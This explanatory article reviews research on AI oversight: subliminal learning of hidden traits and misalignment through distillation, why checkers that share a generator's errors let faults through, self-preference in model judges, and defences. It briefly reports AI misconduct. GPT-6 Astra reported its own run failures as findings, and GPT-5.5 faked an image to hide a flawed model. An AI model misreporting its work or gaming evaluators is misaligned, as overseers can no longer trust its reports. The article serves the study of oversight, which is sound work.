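The theorem guarantees that the student moves in the teacher's overall direction, but not that every trait transfers. Suppose a model's output is its first parameter times x₁ plus its second times x₂. The student starts with both parameters at 0, while the teacher's are 1 and 2, and the second parameter controls a liking for owls. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output is −1 and the student's is 0, so a training step of size 0.1 moves the student's parameters to (−0.1, 0.1) and the owl parameter rises. On the input (3, −1),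 the same step from the same start moves them to (0.3, −0.1), and the owl parameter falls. In both cases, the dot product of the student's movement with the teacher's parameters is 0.1, so the student moves in the teacher's overall direction even when the owl parameter falls.

The result also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that holds near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that the student stays aligned with the teacher over a long training run. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) note that the exact symmetry behind the result breaks down over many steps, although part of it survives.

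In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined full training runs of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

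The student's training steps for copying the extra outputs pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, the student's accuracy at recognizing digits fell to 10%, but it copied the extra outputs as well as before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing text. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in this direction. The shift makes the model mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered choice of numbers. The student learns to reproduce that choice by acquiring nearly the same shift, so it also comes to like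 cats. Another model represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't produce the shift.

When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the direction explains most of the effect but not all of it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma. This also suggests that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights rather than on meaning.

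### How fragile the effect is

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters alone and learning a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three open models trained this way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies to the GPT-4.1 results. Kitkana and Arora's digit network shows that transfer is possible without LoRA, at least in a small network.

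Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student trained and tested with Qwen's usual opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. It did so in only 12.9% when the test omitted that instruction, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. A test whose prompts differ from those in the training data could therefore miss an acquired trait.

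The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. Egan and colleagues found it with sequences of names, colours and minerals, with answers to common-sense questions, and with news summaries, using control students throughout. Its strength varied, and students trained on news summaries acquired a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) reports that student models trained only on numbers also represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours, and was similar whether the teacher had been told to love or hate the trait.

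Xie and Hu point out that subliminal learning, unlike model collapse, takes a single round and needn't make the student worse at its task. They leave open whether a trait survives several rounds of distillation.

### When the teacher only scores the student's text

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of training a student model from a teacher that had learned to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, but without the harmful training. In the first method, the student copied the teacher's answers after another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had removed the harmful ones. In the second, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each word. In the third, the student learned to match the teacher's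 probabilities for every possible next word.

The table shows how often Llama students gave harmful but coherent answers afterwards. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

| Training method | Prompts on varied topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
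| Matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The filter may have missed subtly bad advice in the answers on varied topics. That explanation is less likely for mathematics problems, where the rates were lower but still well above the original model's.

The second method is the most relevant to whether models can check each other, because the teacher acts as a checker by scoring text that the student wrote. The teacher's misalignment reached the student through those scores. In a separate run, Askin and colleagues filtered the student's answers before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of them, but the student became just as misaligned.

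### What a checker would have to detect

CycleGAN's loss rewards the signal, and both generators change during training to make it work. A better-designed loss could remove that incentive. Subliminal learning is a by-product of imitation. The teacher in Cloud's experiment is already fixed when the student trains and isn't rewarded for passing on its preference for owls, so distillation has no such incentive to remove.

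The evidence is also spread differently across outputs. Each of CycleGAN's maps contains the pattern, and increasing the map's contrast reveals it, but a single list of numbers reveals very little. Liu and colleagues measured how much more likely each list was under the trait instruction than under neutral ones. For single lists, this measure correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the immediate effect of training on that list. For groups of lists, its correlation with the student's drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. A checker that accepts or rejects one output at a time therefore has almost no evidence to use, even if the whole dataset carries a strong signal.

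Some defences change the student's training instead. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever its probabilities moved too far in the direction of a known trait. This cut Qwen's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and its owl preference from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. However, the developer has to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues' method doesn't require that. They trained copies of one model on data that the same teacher had produced for different tasks, then compared how the parameters changed. The skills varied between tasks, but the trait changed the parameters in much the same way each time. Subtracting this common change removed the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could use this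 to identify an unknown trait. But the method always returns some direction of change, even when no trait exists. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model, and it might miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

Weakening the signal may not be enough. Kitkana and Arora tried an existing defence that keeps the student close to its starting point early in training, then gradually loosens that constraint. It slowed the digit network's learning, but final accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which developers blocked the internal features behind misaligned behaviour, but the behaviour later returned, apparently through a different mechanism. More generally, training against a monitor can remove the visible signs of a fault without correcting it.

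Replacing the teacher worked better in Askin and colleagues' experiments. When a misaligned student trained with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the student's rate of harmful answers close to the original model's without filtering the data.

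## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the generator

Suppose a generator gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and a checker misses 20% of wrong answers. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the generator's mistakes, 2 of the 10 errors get through. But if the checker shares half of the generator's mistakes, perhaps because both models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, it accepts all 5 of those errors and misses 1 of the other 5, so 6 get through.

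Adding checkers helps a lot in the first case and very little in the second. The table is based on the assumptions that every checker must accept an answer and that the checkers' other misses are independent.

| Number of checkers | Errors that get through, nothing shared | Errors that get through, same half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

Adding more checkers that share the same half cannot bring the last column below 5%. A developer could easily overlook this by testing the checker on another generator's errors, because it might miss only 20% of those but misses 60% of this generator's.

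### Co-training and the independence condition

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) analysed a case in which two learners can safely label data for each other. The task was to recognise the home pages of university courses. One learner used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links to it. Both started from 12 labelled pages. In each round, each learner labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both trained on the enlarged collection. The combined learners had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 pages alone.

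The proof requires each kind of evidence to be enough on its own to classify a page, given enough labels. It also requires the two kinds to be independent once the true class is known. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page must not help predict the words in its links.

Under the independence condition, one learner's mistakes act like random noise for the other. If the page learner mislabels a fifth of the course pages, the links to those pages look like the links to the rest, and the link learner can average the errors out. But if the page learner labels every seminar page as a course, and links to those pages usually contain the word "seminar", the link learner learns the same mistake and its labels agree with the page learner's. The consensus trap in majority-vote training is an extreme version of this problem, because a single model supplies both the answers and the labels.

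Two language models that check each other are usually far from independent, because they were trained on much of the same text and are given the same question.

### CAPA, a measure of shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure what they share, because accurate models agree on all the questions they both get right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For two models that are 50% accurate, the figure is 50%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

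error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It still counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the formula but redefined both kinds of agreement for multiple-choice questions. They call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

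observed agreement = average over questions of (sum over options of p₁ × p₂)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to an option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option. The observed figure is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. The expected figure is that chance for two models that are as accurate as these but make unrelated mistakes.

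As an example, take two models that each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers.

| The models' mistakes | Same answer given | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Same 20 questions, different wrong answers | 80% | 1 | 0.42 |
| Unrelated | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| No question in common | 60% | −0.25 | −0.15 |

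A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the generator's would catch all 20 errors in the second row and none in the first.

### Similar judges and different teachers

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

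Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across judges. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since models that resemble a good judge are often good themselves. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for every judge. Developers who choose another model as judge to avoid self-grading may therefore still get a biased grade. The experiment doesn't establish cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

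Differences in their mistakes also help when one model teaches another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a task, then had them label training data for larger models with 7 to 9 billion. Averaged over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the small models' (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

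To find out where the gain came from, the team also trained a version of each student on the true labels. On test questions that the teacher got right and this version got wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2% of the time, and it must have learned those answers from the teacher. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the label-trained version got right, the teacher-trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often avoided the teacher's errors. If the teacher and student had made identical mistakes from the start, neither kind of improvement would have been possible.

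The most accurate models, which developers would most like to use as checkers, also seem to be the most alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Training on shared synthetic data may contribute, because it makes models' outputs converge.

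### How often two wrong models give the same answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used published answers from 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm. They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic the models share adds to this rate of agreement when the others stay the same.

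| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer in how often two models made the same mistakes. A checker from another company would therefore offer limited protection if both models were among the best. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

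Some of this agreement has causes other than shared misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose them more often. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, in which case two good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of apparent errors for good models than for weaker ones, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy in both studies.

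Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. In an invented example, a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60. Of the weaker model's 40 errors, 15 are on questions the judge also gets wrong, and in 9 of those both give the same wrong answer. The judge accepts those 9 and the 55 answers that both got right, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A stronger model with 90 correct answers could score only 83, if the judge rejects 12 correct answers to questions it got wrong itself and accepts 5 errors that the two share.

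Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. Using such a judge's scores as a reward would train a generator to copy the judge's errors and penalise it for correcting them.

A simulation of hiring shows how little is gained by using many similar models. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

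### Self-preference

A checker shares the most mistakes with the generator when both are the same model. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Models that the researchers trained to be better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

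Laurito, Davis and colleagues found a broader preference in *AIs Favoring AIs*. They had models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between products or academic papers, some described by a person and some by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards those described by a language model.

A model may favor its own answers without recognizing them as its own. A reader's comment on Panickssery's work points out that to mark an answer, a model implicitly answers the question itself and compares the two. Its second answer will usually match its first, so it marks the first as right. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions two other possible explanations. A model may prefer familiar text, or it may treat a certain style as good and so both write in that style and reward it.

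The same paper tested identity directly by telling a model that it was a different one. The model then favored its assigned identity over its true one. This experiment concerned attitudes to named models and companies, so it doesn't explain why a judge accepts a wrong proof in its own style.

The main objection is that a better model should prefer its own answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a rival 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, only the model is right on 32 and only the rival on 12. A perfect, unbiased judge would choose the model's answer on 32 of those 44 questions, or 73%. The test for bias is therefore how the model judges the 12 questions that only the rival got right.

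Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematical, factual and programming questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them to correct answers. They did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Other studies cited in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that the bias persists after controlling for answer quality and extends to models of the same family.

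Newer models still prefer their own text to text by people and other models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on a retest of 50 known traits in 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but this preference had grown stronger.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on its staff's own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard for employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work, so quality doesn't explain that preference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own mistake. It ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output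 so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

When a model is the only judge, it is harder to tell whether it favors its own work or does better work. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, check all 135 papers. It found no violations of research integrity in 11 of its own 15 papers, compared with 10 of the other 120. GPT-6 Astra may have done the best work, but scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. A second judge from another developer would have made the result easier to interpret.

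### Judging research proposals

When a model judges whether research is worth doing, there is no answer key to check its judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

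With 92 pairs, guessing would score within about 5 points of 50% roughly two-thirds of the time. So the 60% is modest evidence of skill, and a score slightly below half is weak evidence that a model's taste is worse than random. Still, models that had improved greatly at mathematics and programming showed no sign of improvement here, and a judge that performs at chance is useless as a filter before retraining.

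In *rTaste* (2026), language models read a new paper, suggested five inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and chose among their own suggestions. They were better at proposing experiments than at judging the ones they had proposed. Three language models audited the results, so this finding depends partly on the kind of judgment it casts doubt on.

Models from different companies also seem to have similar taste. *TIGER* (2026) had language models and PhD-level researchers choose between research ideas. It then trained a separate reward model on each one's choices and tested how well it predicted the others' choices.

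| Whose choices | Trained on Gemini 3.7 | Trained on Haiku | Trained on researcher 1 | Trained on researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Researcher 1 | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Researcher 2 | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Although Gemini comes from Google and Haiku from Anthropic, a reward model trained on either one's preferences predicted the other's almost as well as those it was trained on. Both reward models were close to chance at predicting the second researcher's preferences. If Haiku checked Gemini's choice of research ideas, it would nearly always agree, but its agreement would be little evidence that a human expert would agree too. Two people are a small sample, and all the reward models started from the same Qwen model, which may have learned some preferences more easily than others.

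### Checkers from another model family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to use a checker from a different model family than the generator. They compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, having them check their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Checking across families was especially effective at improving the final answers. Post-training made models less useful for improving their own answers but more useful for improving those of other families.

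Carro and colleagues found that mixed panels of judges resolved disagreements better than panels of similar models. A checker from another family is also less likely to have picked up hidden traits from the generator's data, since these traits rarely passed between different base models.

The benefit depends on how good the available checker is. Suppose again that the generator gets 10% of its answers wrong.

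| Checker | Share of the generator's mistakes it also makes | Other mistakes it misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 50% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Other family, equally skilled | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Other family, less skilled | 20% | 40% | 5.2% |

Switching to the less skilled checker from another model family gains almost nothing. Skill can also make up for similarity between models. In Elasky and colleagues' successful debate pairings, a more skilled critic helped a judge from its own family.

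Using both a related checker and an unrelated one rejects more right answers and takes more compute. If each independently rejects 10% of right answers and both must accept, the share of right answers lost rises from 10% to 19%. The developer also has to run a second model on every answer and, during training, keep another set of parameters in memory. RARO avoided the extra memory use by training one model as both generator and checker.

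A developer can measure how much the checker's mistakes overlap with the generator's by testing both on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the error estimate against ground truth for each pair of judge and model, since a correction for one model may not suit another. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard, normally uses human evaluators. When its team tried an AI judge, the judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

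A judge from another family might not have helped, because the team traced the problem to a weakness that current AI agents share. They are poor at opening an architectural model in professional software and inspecting it, which an evaluator has to do to judge the model. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model was flawed. Any judge that looked only at the picture could miss the flaws.

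Giving the checker different evidence can therefore matter more than changing its model family. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that carried out studies and criticised each other's work over 12 weeks. When the agents evaluated only the text of the papers, they often overlooked errors in the experimental code. In the final week, one group of agents started a journal, where running the code and data revealed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.
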